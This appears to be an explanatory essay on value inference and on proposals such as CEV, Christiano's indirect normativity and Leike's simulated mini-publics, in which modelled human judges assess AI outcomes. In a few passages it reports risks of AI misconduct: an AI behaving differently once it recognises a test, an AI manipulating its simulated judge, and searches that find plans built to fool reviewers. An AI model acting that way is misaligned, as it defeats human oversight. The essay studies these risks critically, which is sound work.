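# Committees of simulated human judges: does averaging modelled people correct errors in inferring values?

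## What a committee of simulated judges is meant to correct

Value inference is the estimation of what a person values from their reactions, choices or statements. Economists do this when they infer preferences from purchases. Video platforms do it crudely when they treat watch time as a sign that the viewer was glad to have watched. Such estimates often go wrong, and one proposed remedy is a committee of simulated judges. The committee is a set of computer models of people, each of which gives a verdict on a proposed outcome, together with a rule for combining the verdicts into one. The hope, as with crowds of real people, is that judges who err separately will err in different directions, so that their errors partly cancel. How far this holds for modelled people depends on the kinds of mistake that occur in value inference.

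Suppose a system reads a woman's messages and, with her permission, watches her face through her phone and laptop. Over a few weeks it records how the woman, Ruth, reacts to an evening alone, a hard project at work and a party. Alone, she looks flat and writes to nobody. Over the project she frowns, swears and complains to her sister. At the party she laughs for most of three hours. From this record the system infers which feelings to bring about in her and plans her next month, with a party every weekend, company on most weeknights, and a polite refusal when her manager offers another project of the same kind. That may be a good month for Ruth, but it may be a bad one if she needs the empty evenings and regards the project, frustrations included, as the best thing she did all year.

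### From an event to an inferred value

Several steps lie between the party and the system's conclusion about parties. An event happens to Ruth, and she appraises it by comparing it, mostly without deliberation, with what she wanted and expected. The appraisal produces a feeling, which leaves some sign that a machine can record, such as an expression, a phrase or a number on a questionnaire. The system then infers a value from that sign, namely that Ruth cares about company.

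The idea of appraisal comes from the psychology of emotion. On this view, sadness follows from judging that something is gone for good, so a death and a lost first love can both cause it although they have nothing physical in common. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) builds on this psychology to define values as concepts that group together situations in which a person once found reward, and that have taken on a positive or negative feeling as a result. A value-learning system would first map a person's sources of reward and then the feelings attached to her concepts. If it was unsure about a scenario, it would model how rewarding she would find living in it. Planning Ruth's month is a small example of this.

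A more exact model of part of the chain concerns onlookers, and how they predict what someone else will feel. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, took their setting from a British television game in which two players each secretly choose to split a pot of money or to steal it. Two splitters share the pot, a lone stealer takes all of it, and two stealers leave with nothing. The model first infers what a player wanted from what the player did, by Bayes's rule:

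P(values, beliefs | action) ∝ P(action | values, beliefs) × P(values, beliefs)

The values cover money, fairness and the wish to look good in front of the audience. The first term on the right comes from assuming that a player picks an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × expected utility). As λ rises, the player goes from choosing almost at random to nearly always taking the better option. The model then computes appraisals of what the player got and how it compares with what the player expected and with what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. A last step, fitted to the ratings of 554 people, turns these appraisals into intensities of 20 emotions.

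The model's predictions matched those of a fresh group of observers at 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. The match fell to 0.76 when the researchers removed the inference from the player's choice, and to 0.66 when they removed every motive except money. Observers apparently reason from a theory of what the player cared about. Houlihan and colleagues deliberately did not address whether that theory is true of real players. Ruth's system works in the other direction, from feelings to values, and needs the same sort of theory.

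A system can also skip the appraisal and learn the link between event and feeling from data. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) collected reports of 27 emotions from about 13 viewers for each of 61,046 silent videos. Its best model named one of the viewers' three strongest emotions for 68.9% of test videos, compared with 35.7% for a rule that always answers "amusement". For a subset of the videos, the study also collected judgements of which of two was more pleasant to watch. The viewers' reported joy predicted these judgements 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while all 27 emotions together predicted them 89.6% of the time. A system that mostly counts Ruth's smiles is therefore using a poor signal even for what she finds pleasant.

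### Where the errors come in

Ruth's mood and bodily state affect how she appraises a situation. Sotala cites rats that dislike an intensely salty taste but begin to like it when they are short of salt, and people who suddenly find a familiar route unpleasant when they are alone outdoors at night. A flat evening alone after a week of bad sleep is therefore weak evidence of how Ruth feels about evenings alone in general. Personal history also affects appraisal. Someone assaulted on a particular street may come to fear it, and the fear can spread to whatever might lead back to its source. A system that knows Ruth only as a typical woman of her age and occupation will miss all of this, and adding a brief description of her does not fix the problem. When Houlihan and colleagues gave observers a player's photograph and a line such as "Software engineer at Google", the observers adjusted their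 predictions for that player but disagreed about the adjustment, and the model's agreement with their average adjustment was only 0.44.

Errors can also arise in the step from feeling to sign. In *PAIR*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a system rather like Ruth's for 14 days with 19 adults, who described events from their day and rated their own feelings on nine-point scales, over 1,093 sessions. A language model reconstructed the appraisal, estimated the feeling, and steered a short conversation towards a better one. Its estimates of how pleasant the feeling was correlated with the person's own rating at 0.68 and were off by 1.2 points on average. For arousal, meaning how worked up the person was, the correlation was 0.24. The system worked from text, even when people spoke, so it couldn't use their tone of voice. One participant found her emotions taken "way too extreme", and another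 had to separate venting from real anger. Participants never saw the estimates, and their sense of being understood had little to do with how accurate the estimates were, so Ruth could be quite content with a system that misreads her. The error on pleasantness did not fall reliably over the 14 days, although the system kept a running record of its earlier errors.

The final inference, from feeling to value, can fail even if the earlier steps succeed. Wanting and liking are distinct processes in the brain, and a person can crave what she does not enjoy. Three-year-olds who know that they will receive the tray they do *not* point at still tend to point at the one with more treats, but we wouldn't conclude that they prefer fewer. Sotala gives priority to liking for reasons like these, but calls the choice a preliminary conjecture. If pleasant feeling marks what Ruth values, then the project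 doesn't count as something she values, even if the camera reads her frown accurately.

### Idiosyncratic error, shared error and real difference

For a committee, the cause of an error matters less than how many judges make it. Idiosyncratic error is peculiar to one judge and unrelated to the others' errors. Shared error is common to the judges. Part of it may be constant bias, which is the same in every case, and the rest affects the judges on the same cases. The figures from Quan and colleagues show roughly how the size of a constant bias can vary. The first estimates of pleasantness were 0.2 points too high on average, which is small beside a typical miss of 1.2. The estimates of arousal after the conversation were 1.1 points too low on average, beside a typical miss of 2.0, and ten copies of that estimator would share this bias.

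The same cause can produce either kind of error, depending on the committee's setup. Suppose Ruth had a headache on the night of the party. If every judge works from the recording of that night, the headache misleads all of them, and the error is shared. If the system has recordings of twenty parties and gives each judge a different one, the headache misleads only one judge in twenty.

Real difference is disagreement that comes from different values rather than from error. Two viewers who report different feelings about the same video can both be right, but two observers who predict different levels of envy in the same contestant can't, because he feels only one level of envy. Mazeika and colleagues made two datasets that treat disagreement in opposite ways. The emotion dataset keeps the full spread of responses. The pleasantness dataset keeps only pairs on which at least eight of nine viewers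 agreed, which makes the labels cleaner but removes most of the cases where viewers' tastes really differ. High accuracy on these pairs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy for someone with unusual tastes, and Mazeika and colleagues warn against reading their labels as true of individuals.

### What the committee does

The system builds many simulated judges rather than acting on its single estimate of Ruth. Each judge is a model of a real or typical person, and some may be models of Ruth herself. Each gives a verdict on the proposed month, either separately or after exchanging arguments with the others, and the system acts on the combined verdict. The committee is meant to reproduce a target verdict, which in this case might be what Ruth would say after living through the month. If one judge overrates parties because of a quirk in how it was built and another underrates them, their average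 should be closer to the target than a typical judge's verdict is, though how much closer depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

A committee of simulated judges differs from a vote among AI models answering as themselves, such as when developers have three language models grade the same answer and take the majority. The goal of such a vote is usually a correct answer, whereas a simulated judge is meant to answer as a particular person would. If that person is prejudiced against parties, a judge that corrects the prejudice instead of reproducing it has made an error. The two arrangements can look alike from outside, since a single language model may play every person on the committee.

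### What reactions alone cannot settle

Every judge needs a rule for inferring Ruth's values from her reactions, and no record of her reactions is enough to determine that rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a version of this for behaviour. They split a person into a reward function R, which scores what she does in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into conduct and contains all her good sense, laziness and bias. An observer who knows all her conduct, π, knows only that p(R) = π. Every R satisfies this equation for some p, because a planner can produce π whatever reward function it is given. So if Ruth goes to parties, she may like them and pursue them sensibly, detest them and consistently act against her own interest, or want nothing at all and simply go. Further observation does not help,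 because the proof already assumes that the observer knows her behaviour in every situation.

The surprising part of the paper is that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual solution to such a problem, fails too. The absurd readings are about as short as a reading can be, since they need little more than a description of what Ruth does. Any sensible reading also has a mirror image, in which she wants the reverse of everything and plans as though each reward were its opposite. This predicts the same conduct and adds only two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann prove these points for any reasonable programming language. They also conjecture, with supporting arguments, that the sensible reading is markedly more complex than the absurd ones.

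Their poker example shows the problem without the mathematics. Alice holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is stronger. These opposite motives lead to the same action. Even if we watched how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, we could learn nothing from it without already assuming something about how she acts on her wishes.

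The result also applies to emotional reactions, even though a feeling seems closer to a value than an action does. If a map from values to reactions replaces the planner in the proof, a map that ignores its input will again fit any values to any reactions. An online essay, *Normative assumptions*, gives the example of regret, which is evidence about values only if the observer assumes that people regret the right things. It also considers a thought experiment about anchoring, the tendency to offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. Most people call that a bias. If the offers shift because the seller complimented or insulted the buyer, the verdict is less clear, and if the whole exchange is broadcast to the public, the shift looks perfectly rational. The offers change in the same way each time, so the verdict depends on the onlooker's view of what a person may properly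 care about.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) claims to recover the values behind a choice from the choice itself, in fine detail and with calibrated uncertainty. This need not contradict the argument above, because such a method assumes a model of how people turn values into choices, and fixing that model, p, leaves the equation with far fewer solutions. The λ in the television-game model also limits the solutions, by assuming that people's choices vary randomly around the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this assumption poorly describes people whose mistakes lean consistently one way.

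People nonetheless infer what others want constantly, and they often agree. Armstrong's explanation is that humans share an empathy faculty that varies little from person to person. Two onlookers who watch Ruth reach similar conclusions about what she wants, and Ruth, who applies the same faculty to herself and has inside access, mostly agrees with them. That is good enough for ordinary life, where situations are of the kind the faculty evolved to handle, and it is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the theorem makes value inference hopeless. But the agreement comes from the shared faculty as well as from the evidence, and the faculty differs slightly between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Joan Miller's finding that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which some people reversed their view of which choice was rational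 after hearing an argument for the other side.

If all the judges on a committee share one such assumption, they will all be wrong wherever it is wrong. Suppose that a thousand simulated judges all take a frown to mean dislike. They may differ in age, politics and temperament, and they may disagree about the parties, but they will all vote to refuse the project, and so would a second thousand built the same way. Human labellers who mark the doubtful readings bring assumptions of their own; as *Normative assumptions* puts it in a similar case, the scheme uses the biases of some people to assess the biases of others. A judge built on a different assumption, for instance that absorption in a task counts for more than a pleasant face, would at least dissent. Ruth's frowns fit either assumption equally well, so choosing between them takes something beyond the record of her reactions.

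## Proposals to let simulated people judge outcomes

Ruth's record doesn't show whether she hated the project or loved it. A friend might decide by imagining what she would say about it at the end of the month. Since 2004, several writers have proposed that AI systems do something similar on a much larger scale, and act on what people would say after learning more, thinking longer or talking to one another. The proposals differ in whom they simulate and which mistakes the simulation is meant to remove, and they rely less on averaging than the word "committee" suggests.

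### Acting where extrapolated people agree

The oldest proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) offered in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as a goal for an AI far more intelligent than any person. According to the wiki entry of the same name on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, the AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converge.

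Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, turns this into a procedure. It starts with everyone now alive, including small children and tribes that have never heard of AI. For each person, the AI works out what they would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments, and understood their own motives better. Better knowledge is the simplest change. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you bring lemonade because you can guess that the friend would want it if they knew what was there. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might change their mind after considering more arguments. A campaigner against green shoes might stop if he saw a printout of his emotions that showed how bitter he was towards the people who wear them. An extrapolated Ruth would know what it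 feels like to live through a month of parties, so her verdict could contradict both her frown and her present opinion.

The AI then acts only where the extrapolated wishes agree. Nearly everyone would presumably want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, so it prevents that. It leaves pizza toppings alone because people would go on disagreeing about them. A few people with a strong wish can outweigh many with a weak one, so agreement doesn't require a majority. For example, vegans could secure protection for animals if most other people cared little either way.

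Arbital takes this idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates for different views bargain and can spend most of their influence on the matter they care about most. The bargaining rule needs care. In Bostrom's original version, a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator if the talks fail, and Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to spiteful delegates. Suppose 1% of delegates want hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For everyone else, the expected value of a breakdown is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing, so they would give up the whole future to avoid it. Yudkowsky accepted the point and added that anyone who could miss it, possibly himself included, is not reliably clever enough to implement CEV.

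CEV is meant to remove ignorance, haste and self-deception by idealising each person. Because the AI acts only where people agree, using many people also makes a mistake about one of them unlikely to lead to action. A fault in the extrapolation method is more dangerous, since it would affect every extrapolated person and could make them appear to agree. Arbital says that if the extrapolated people agree on nothing, the builders have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate and should think again. But it warns that a team that tried a dozen definitions until one passed would probably end up with the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

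Looking at the result before acting on it also has a drawback, because it tempts the builders to overrule it. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a CEV, inspect the future it recommends, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. One compromise lets a single person see the result and answer only "proceed" or "stop". Another gives extrapolated versions of the project's contributors a yes-or-no vote on everyone's CEV. If they vote no, the AI tries again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors vote no again, the AI shuts down. This vote protects against a majority with appalling values, but less well against a faulty extrapolation method, because the same method produces the contributors' votes.

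Idealisation can also go too far. The philosopher David Sobel objected to such theories because a perfected adviser might find the ordinary person's life so diminished that it would recommend death. A reader of the Arbital entry suggests giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time, so that it would see the person as misinformed rather than hopeless. This restriction seems sensible, but it also limits how many errors extrapolation can correct.

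Yudkowsky added a note to the 2004 paper saying that the text had gone out of date within two days but was still roughly right. According to Arbital, CEV is much too difficult a goal for anyone's first advanced AI, partly because even "know more" is hard to specify. Yet *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, which proposes an alternative, states that no other replacement has been widely accepted.

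### One person with unlimited time

CEV does not specify the computation that would extrapolate a person. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gave a definition precise enough to write down as mathematics. Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by describing a process that would work it out. This is attractive because the right goal is hard to state directly. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that computers have learned to recognise dog breeds, which people can do but can't describe exactly, whereas people don't even agree that they know how to act ethically. Christiano did not consider his definition an adequate solution, only the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction.

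The definition uses H, a mathematical description of one particular person, and T, an idealised computer with no limit on time or memory. A program could in principle find H by searching through possible models for one that explains measurements of that person's brain. H works at T for as long as necessary and finally enters a number, which the AI aims to make as high as possible. The AI's conduct can affect the number because H has enough computing power to simulate worlds like ours, see what the AI does in them, and score it. The AI only has to reason about what H would probably enter, without running any of this, much as we can guess that H would not reward torture.

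Christiano explains in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, his LessWrong post announcing the idea, and in the discussion below it that H begins alone but could build a community to work with. Its members could be copies of H, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. The AI's designers therefore choose one person, H, who then chooses the committee. Its members help H think and have a vote only if H gives them one.

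Christiano hopes that reflection and, to a lesser extent, discussion will correct the errors of H, the simulated person. Centuries of thought and unlimited computing should remove ignorance and haste, and colleagues could supply expertise that H lacks. The setup is poorly suited to averaging out errors, because copies of H share H's blind spots. Emulated strangers would bring different views, but H chooses them and decides when to stop listening to them.

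Participants in the LessWrong discussion worry about what such a life would do to someone. One asks Christiano to imagine that a kidnapper shuts him in a box for the rest of his life to decide whether to cure a man of cancer. Christiano might become mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. He replies that the comparison leaves out the computer, and that one of the first things H would probably do is create extremely pleasant surroundings. But someone who can summon any company or pleasure may put the question off indefinitely, and early choices about the environment may change the character of the person who makes the later ones. Another participant thinks that building a productive community while preventing everyone's values from drifting is far too hard for one person.

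Christiano grants part of this. He says H would realise that the whole situation was hypothetical when he found an apparently infinite computer, and might then change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Another participant takes the worry further, suggesting that if our real values have a large selfish component, the simulated people might direct the AI to serve them instead of us.

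Years later Christiano reworked the definition to rely on people much more like real ones. They live in the real world under an AI's protection, judge what they want their own future to look like, and can delegate to slightly later people in the same position. Ideally, they could not tell that they were helping to define the goal. This removes much of the strangeness, but Christiano sees a new difficulty in that people who discover that something went wrong in their past may not want to report it, because correcting it would mean that their version of the world never comes about.

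### Training on recorded deliberations

In *A proposal for importing society's values*, Jan Leike (2023) describes something far more modest, which he thought a small team could build with the language models of the day. Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, published the proposal on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, with a subtitle presenting it as a step towards CEV. His examples are questions chatbots face constantly, such as whether to refuse a request for a racist joke or what to say about abortion. Company employees mostly settled these questions, and Leike wanted the public to have more say.

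The model for his proposal is the mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who learn about an issue, discuss it and reach a decision. A reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months, while developers need answers to millions of questions. Leike therefore wants a cheap approximation, and would leave important decisions to real people. There are four steps:

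1. Developers collect questions that turn on values, such as grey areas in a content policy, and leave out mathematics and plain matters of fact.
2. They pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions and record everything. AI assistants write neutral briefings and help participants understand one another.
3. They train a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two that the participant has written about the experiences and convictions behind their views. Leike prefers such texts to demographic labels because people within a demographic group often disagree.
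4. For a new question, copies of the model, each with a different background text, hold a new discussion, and an aggregation rule turns it into an answer.

The simulated people could debate until they find a compromise, or hold a ranked vote. They could also use quadratic voting, in which the price of votes on an issue rises with the square of the number bought, so a minority can still buy influence on the issues it cares about most. Real voters can undermine this by trading votes, but a designer can prevent simulated voters from doing so. A vote without discussion would resemble virtual democracy or jury learning, which combine the predicted verdicts of modelled people. The designer could also make the debaters more willing to compromise than the people they imitate, though Leike notes that this would make them less faithful to those people.

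Leike imagines a button under each ChatGPT reply for users who object to it. Pressing it starts a simulated mini-public that discusses whether the reply was appropriate, and the user can read the discussion or join in. If the mini-public disagrees with ChatGPT, the user can send the case to human reviewers, who may add it to the model's training. At 2023 prices, Leike estimated that a dollar would buy tens of hours of simulated deliberation.

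The proposal relies mainly on diversity and discussion to correct errors. Varied backgrounds should keep the verdict from representing only the developers, and the briefings and arguments should reduce mistakes that come from ignorance. The background texts could describe people who belong to no existing group. Leike's example is a trans man of Asian descent, born in Sweden in the 1950s, who likes the novels of Greg Egan. But he also says that developers must keep checking the simulation against real people, which they can do only for backgrounds that belong to real people who can deliberate. The simulation is therefore hardest to check where it offers more diversity than a real panel could.

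Leike suggests rerunning a deliberation with different participants to see whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depended on who took part. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret because one language model plays every participant. Leike lists stereotypes in the training data among his plan's drawbacks, and a stereotype could persist however many times the deliberation is rerun. He considers comparison with the decisions of real mini-publics the best measure of success, but also the most expensive. Another measure is to ask the original participants how well the model represents them. This is cheaper, but they might rate a model highly merely because it sounds like them.

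Several of the other drawbacks concern learning. Leike thought it would be technically difficult to make a simulated participant learn about a subject and change its mind as a person would. Researchers have since begun to test this. Cleverer participants might decide better, but education and critical thinking also tend to change people's values. Leike wants to represent people as they are now and collect new deliberations when their views change, even though this limits moral progress to human speed. CEV treats a change of mind after learning more as a correction, whereas in Leike's committee the same change is an error if the real participants would not have made it. The two proposals therefore aim at different verdicts, and showing that a committee reproduces one is little evidence about the other.

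### Predicting a real committee

If an argument from an online forum is right, the AI may not need a separate committee of models. Sophie Bridgers and her co-authors had argued that people must keep giving AI systems feedback, since people are the source of information about human values. A commenter replied that a committee of humans reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so an AI that is good at predicting physical systems can work out the committee's verdict, written as Committee(time, proposal), and treat it as feedback. If the prediction is accurate, the committee need not meet. The commenter added that a real committee is more exposed to manipulation than one that exists only in the AI's reasoning.

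Bridgers asked in reply how anyone would know that the prediction was accurate. People have to check it, and although they could check less once the AI had proved reliable, values change and systems drift. An AI that recognised a test might also behave differently afterwards. This seems right, since the commenter's conclusion holds only if the prediction is accurate, and the AI cannot establish that by making more predictions. People could still check a sample of decisions rather than every one, provided that the AI cannot tell in advance which ones they will check.

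Even a perfect prediction of the committee's judgements would include the committee's own mistakes. Bridgers would reduce these mistakes by selecting members carefully, giving them time to reflect, and using AI to help them counter known biases. Members might answer and debate a series of questions, and an AI would use their responses to draft a constitution for itself. They would then criticise the draft, and the AI would point out where their criticisms conflict. The commenter is more pessimistic because people's conclusions shift with what they happen to have read and how someone frames the arguments. The commenter would rather have AI learn an idea of human values that is robust to such shifts.

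Averaging has a small use in Committee(time, proposal) because the time can vary. The AI could predict the verdict on many days and under many framings, then take the mean. This would cancel much of the effect of tiredness or a leading question, but not the members' constant biases.

### Attractive bad options and social pressure

All of these proposals assume that the judges can recognise a bad outcome when they see it. Armstrong's siren worlds challenge this assumption. A siren world is a possible future that someone has designed to look wonderful to whoever inspects it while hiding something terrible. A related danger can arise without a malicious designer, because a system that searches through enough futures for the one its judges like best will tend to find futures that please judges, whatever else they contain.

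Adding more judges gives limited protection. If ten judges each independently miss a certain kind of defect 30% of the time, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. That is excellent for reviewing a hundred plans, but among ten million defective plans, about 59 would get past every judge, and a system that searches for unanimous approval is looking for plans like these. The search becomes much easier if the judges share blind spots. For Ruth's committee, a siren month might be one in which she is smiling whenever anyone looks.

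The AI that takes its goal from simulated people might also try to influence them. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, one participant worries that the AI could get H to enter a goal that is easy to satisfy. Others reply that the simulation should take no outside input, and that H should not run a copy of the AI inside it until H knows how to do so safely. These precautions block direct influence by the AI, but they don't stop the simulated people from producing bad ideas among themselves.

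Armstrong worries in particular about social pressures that go wrong inside the simulation. A comment under *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, an online discussion of another design for value learning, gives some reason for this worry. It suggests that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they are playing, and that many people may want to freeze those views against further reflection. Isolation from the outside world would not remove a hierarchy that forms within a community of simulated people. Freedom from ordinary limits does not always help either. For example, someone might want to make himself completely certain that God exists before thinking any further. He can't do this in real life and may later realise that it was a bad idea, but in a simulation with powerful enough tools he could do it on the first day.

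One answer is to leave such problems to the simulated people. They could set part of the community apart and examine it from outside, so they could guard against any failure that we can foresee. Armstrong doubts that other people, even idealised ones, would notice every problem that he has noticed, or would notice it before they had altered themselves. He concludes that the simulation would need many different people, but notes that this raises the chance of failure through social dynamics. Adding diversity to a committee that discusses its judgments therefore also creates more opportunities for pressure. A milder view in the same exchange is that we only need to give the simulated people a core set of considerations, from which they can work out the rest. Nobody has shown how large that core would have to be.

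### Approximate people

The unlimited computer in Christiano's definition cannot exist, so the proposal depends on whether an AI can reason about H without running H. One participant in the LessWrong discussion fears that in practice the AI might use up the universe trying to work out the answer. Christiano replies that the AI can do any reasoning that we can do, and we can already tell that H would disapprove of torture.

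The strongest objection to this reply changes the definition slightly. It replaces the brain measurements with a cryptographic hash of them, a short code from which no practical computation can recover the original, and adds to the definition an unlimited search that recovers them anyway. The goal is mathematically the same. We can still say that it rules out torture, because we know whose brain the code came from, but the AI can't learn this from the definition, so it may be unable to follow reasoning that is easy for us. Christiano answers that the AI could notice how well humans predict one another and borrow their models, or ask people directly. His critic doubts that an early AI could form a usable model of a human at all, and wonders how we would answer its questions when we can't define torture precisely.

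In practice, then, the judges will be approximations, and it is hard to say what makes an approximation valid. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, suggested that AI systems might learn from idealised humans instead of real ones. A commenter replied that idealised humans may in themselves be worse than real ones, because they could be inaccurate predictions or models that stay sane for only an hour. But they are available where real people aren't, the commenter said, and a good environment can compensate for some of their defects. Dai agreed. The commenter also suggested that imperfect models of people, in a good enough environment, might build more accurate ones, which would build better ones still, until the original errors no longer affected the outcome.

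This could work for errors the models can detect. Given a record of what real people later said, even a crude model might detect that its successor predicts those statements better. The proposal is much less promising where the models themselves decide what counts as better. If the simulated judges all take Ruth's frown to mean dislike, they will not count the same reading as an error in a successor, and they may reject a successor that reads her correctly.

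### Whether simulated people count

Making the simulations more accurate may create a moral problem. The essay *Dreams of AIXI* argues that the simulations used by very powerful minds will approach the fidelity of real worlds and contain conscious beings. If so, consulting a committee of detailed emulations means creating people to answer questions and perhaps deleting them afterwards. Christiano's version could involve far more people, since H might simulate whole Earths, with their wars and famines, to find colleagues. One participant in the LessWrong discussion objects that no moral person would do this. If that is right, a decent H would not recruit colleagues this way.

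The usual reply is that the AI only reasons about these people and never runs them. This is reassuring when the reasoning is abstract, as when the AI concludes that H would dislike torture, but less so for a question like Ruth's, where a reliable answer might require modelling someone's mind in detail over a particular month. Nobody knows how detailed such modelling can get before it creates a person.

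Another participant dislikes both answers to the question of whether simulated people matter as much as living ones. If they do, there could soon be so many of them that an AI would neglect the living and spend its resources on the simulation. If they matter less, the only reason seems to be that they are in a machine. The problem is less serious for the simulated participants in Leike's proposal, because a language model that imitates how someone argues is not an emulation of that person's brain, and the argument from fidelity gives little reason to think that the model has the person's experiences as well as their opinions.

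## Whose values the verdict should represent

Proposals to simulate people disagree about whose verdict the simulation should return. Until a designer settles that, nobody can say that a simulated judge has made an error. Suppose twenty simulated judges rate Ruth's month of parties from 0 to 10. Nineteen give it 8. The twentieth, a model of a woman who values her evenings alone, gives it 2, which lowers the average to 7.7.

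If the target is Ruth's own verdict, and she would rate the month at 8, the dissenting verdict is noise and removing it would improve the average. If the target is what the population values now, and one person in twenty shares the dissenter's view, then 7.7 is correct and removing her verdict would introduce an error. A third possible target is what people would think after reflection, as in extrapolated volition. Suppose the dissenter has lived through a month like this, and the other nineteen would agree with her if they had too. The target is then close to 2, and only her verdict is accurate.

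If a designer doesn't choose whose values the verdict should represent, the choice is left to the method's assumptions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's choices between answers. The method assumes that there is a single true scoring of answers and that everyone's choices reflect it, apart from noise. Under that assumption, a rater with unusual values looks the same as a careless one.

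The reflective target is the hardest of the three to check because nobody has finished reflecting, whereas Ruth can give her own view at the end of the month and a survey can find out what the population thinks. Its appeal is that present judgments can be wrong. Prewitt (2024) argues in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?* that a machine could predict people's moral judgments very well without being right about morality, and that consulting supposedly wise people instead begs the question in a different way. Conitzer and colleagues question whether the "true" values behind people's biases correspond to anything real, and worry that someone could use corrections for those biases to get rid of inconvenient feedback. For example, people sometimes become indecisive when researchers ask them who should receive a kidney. A designer could treat that indecision as noise, or as evidence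 that people find the choice hard.

### Asking judges about themselves or about Ruth

A designer can ask a judge "How would you feel about this?" or "How would Ruth feel about it?" Psychologists call these imagine-self and imagine-other perspective-taking. According to *Virtual Reality Not for "Being Someone"*, an article on empathy, writers often confuse the two despite evidence that they differ.

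The first question draws on the judge's own values. A designer who wants the population's verdict needs to ask it, since twenty guesses about Ruth would reveal little about what the twenty judges value. If the designer wants Ruth's verdict, every difference between a judge's tastes and hers becomes an error. To answer the second question, the judge must put those tastes aside and rely on a theory of Ruth, which may be little more than a stereotype of women her age. Medical ethics requires the second kind of answer from relatives who decide for an incapacitated patient. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) explains that in many parts of the world, under a standard called substituted judgment, relatives must decide as the patient would have, even if they would prefer another choice or think it best.

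People find it hard to infer what others think or feel without projecting their own thoughts and feelings. Trilla, Weigand and Dziobek (2020), in *Affective states influence emotion perception*, put participants in a happy, neutral or sad mood and then showed them faces that mixed happiness with sadness. Participants were more likely to judge the faces happy when they felt happy themselves. A simulated judge that learns from real people's guesses about one another may learn this projection.

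There is only weak evidence that the second question gives much better answers about another person. In *Comparing two types of perspective taking as strategies for detecting distress*, Gouveia, Janvier and colleagues (2017) showed 63 cancer clinicians and nursing students a video in which actors re-created interviews with parents of children with cancer. They asked half the participants to imagine how they would feel in the parents' place, and the other half to imagine how the parents felt. They stopped the video at 18 points to ask what the parent had been thinking or feeling, then compared the answers with the parents' own notes. Agreement was 53.2 out of 100 in the first group and 56.3 in the second, which was not a significant difference. The researchers had designed the study to detect a gap of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. Across both groups, participants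 who concentrated more on their own feelings tended to be less accurate, with correlations of about −0.2 to −0.3 after controlling for empathic traits, but this doesn't show that changing the question would change accuracy.

Answers to the first question still contain some information about other people. *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste* (Fujisaki, Honda and Ueda, 2022) cites earlier findings that people can predict others' satisfaction to some extent from their own enjoyment. If so, strangers' feelings are some evidence about Ruth's, and the system has to decide how much weight to give them relative to her own record.

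### What pooling costs the individual

Let s be the inference's error variance, the average squared gap between the value the system infers for a person and that person's true value. Let t be the variance of people's true values around the population mean. Assume for now that the inference is right on average and that its errors for different people are uncorrelated. Correlated errors would make averaging less useful.

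If the system relies on Ruth's record alone, its mean squared error is s.

If it ignores her record and averages the inferred values of n other people, it can miss for two reasons. Ruth differs from the population mean, which contributes t however many people the system adds. The n people are also only a sample. Each one's inferred value varies around the mean by s + t, because it includes both a real difference and an inference error, and averaging divides this variance by n. The total is

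t + (s + t)/n

The system can also mix the two, with weight w on Ruth's record and 1 − w on the average of very many others. Its mean squared error is then w²s + (1 − w)²t, which is smallest when w = t/(s + t). At that weight it equals

st/(s + t)

The following table gives the mean squared errors for two populations:

| Method | s = 4, t = 1 | s = 4, t = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's record alone | 4 | 4 |
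| Average of 20 other people | 1.25 | 9.65 |
| Best mixture, very many others | 0.8 | 2.77 |

In the first population, people differ little compared with the system's error in inferring their values, so 20 strangers predict Ruth's values much better than her own record does. In the second, using 20 strangers gives more than twice the error of using her record, and even a million strangers would only reduce the error to 9. Replacing a person's record with a committee of other people therefore helps her only where people differ by less than the inference error. With 20 others, the break-even point is t ≈ 0.9s.

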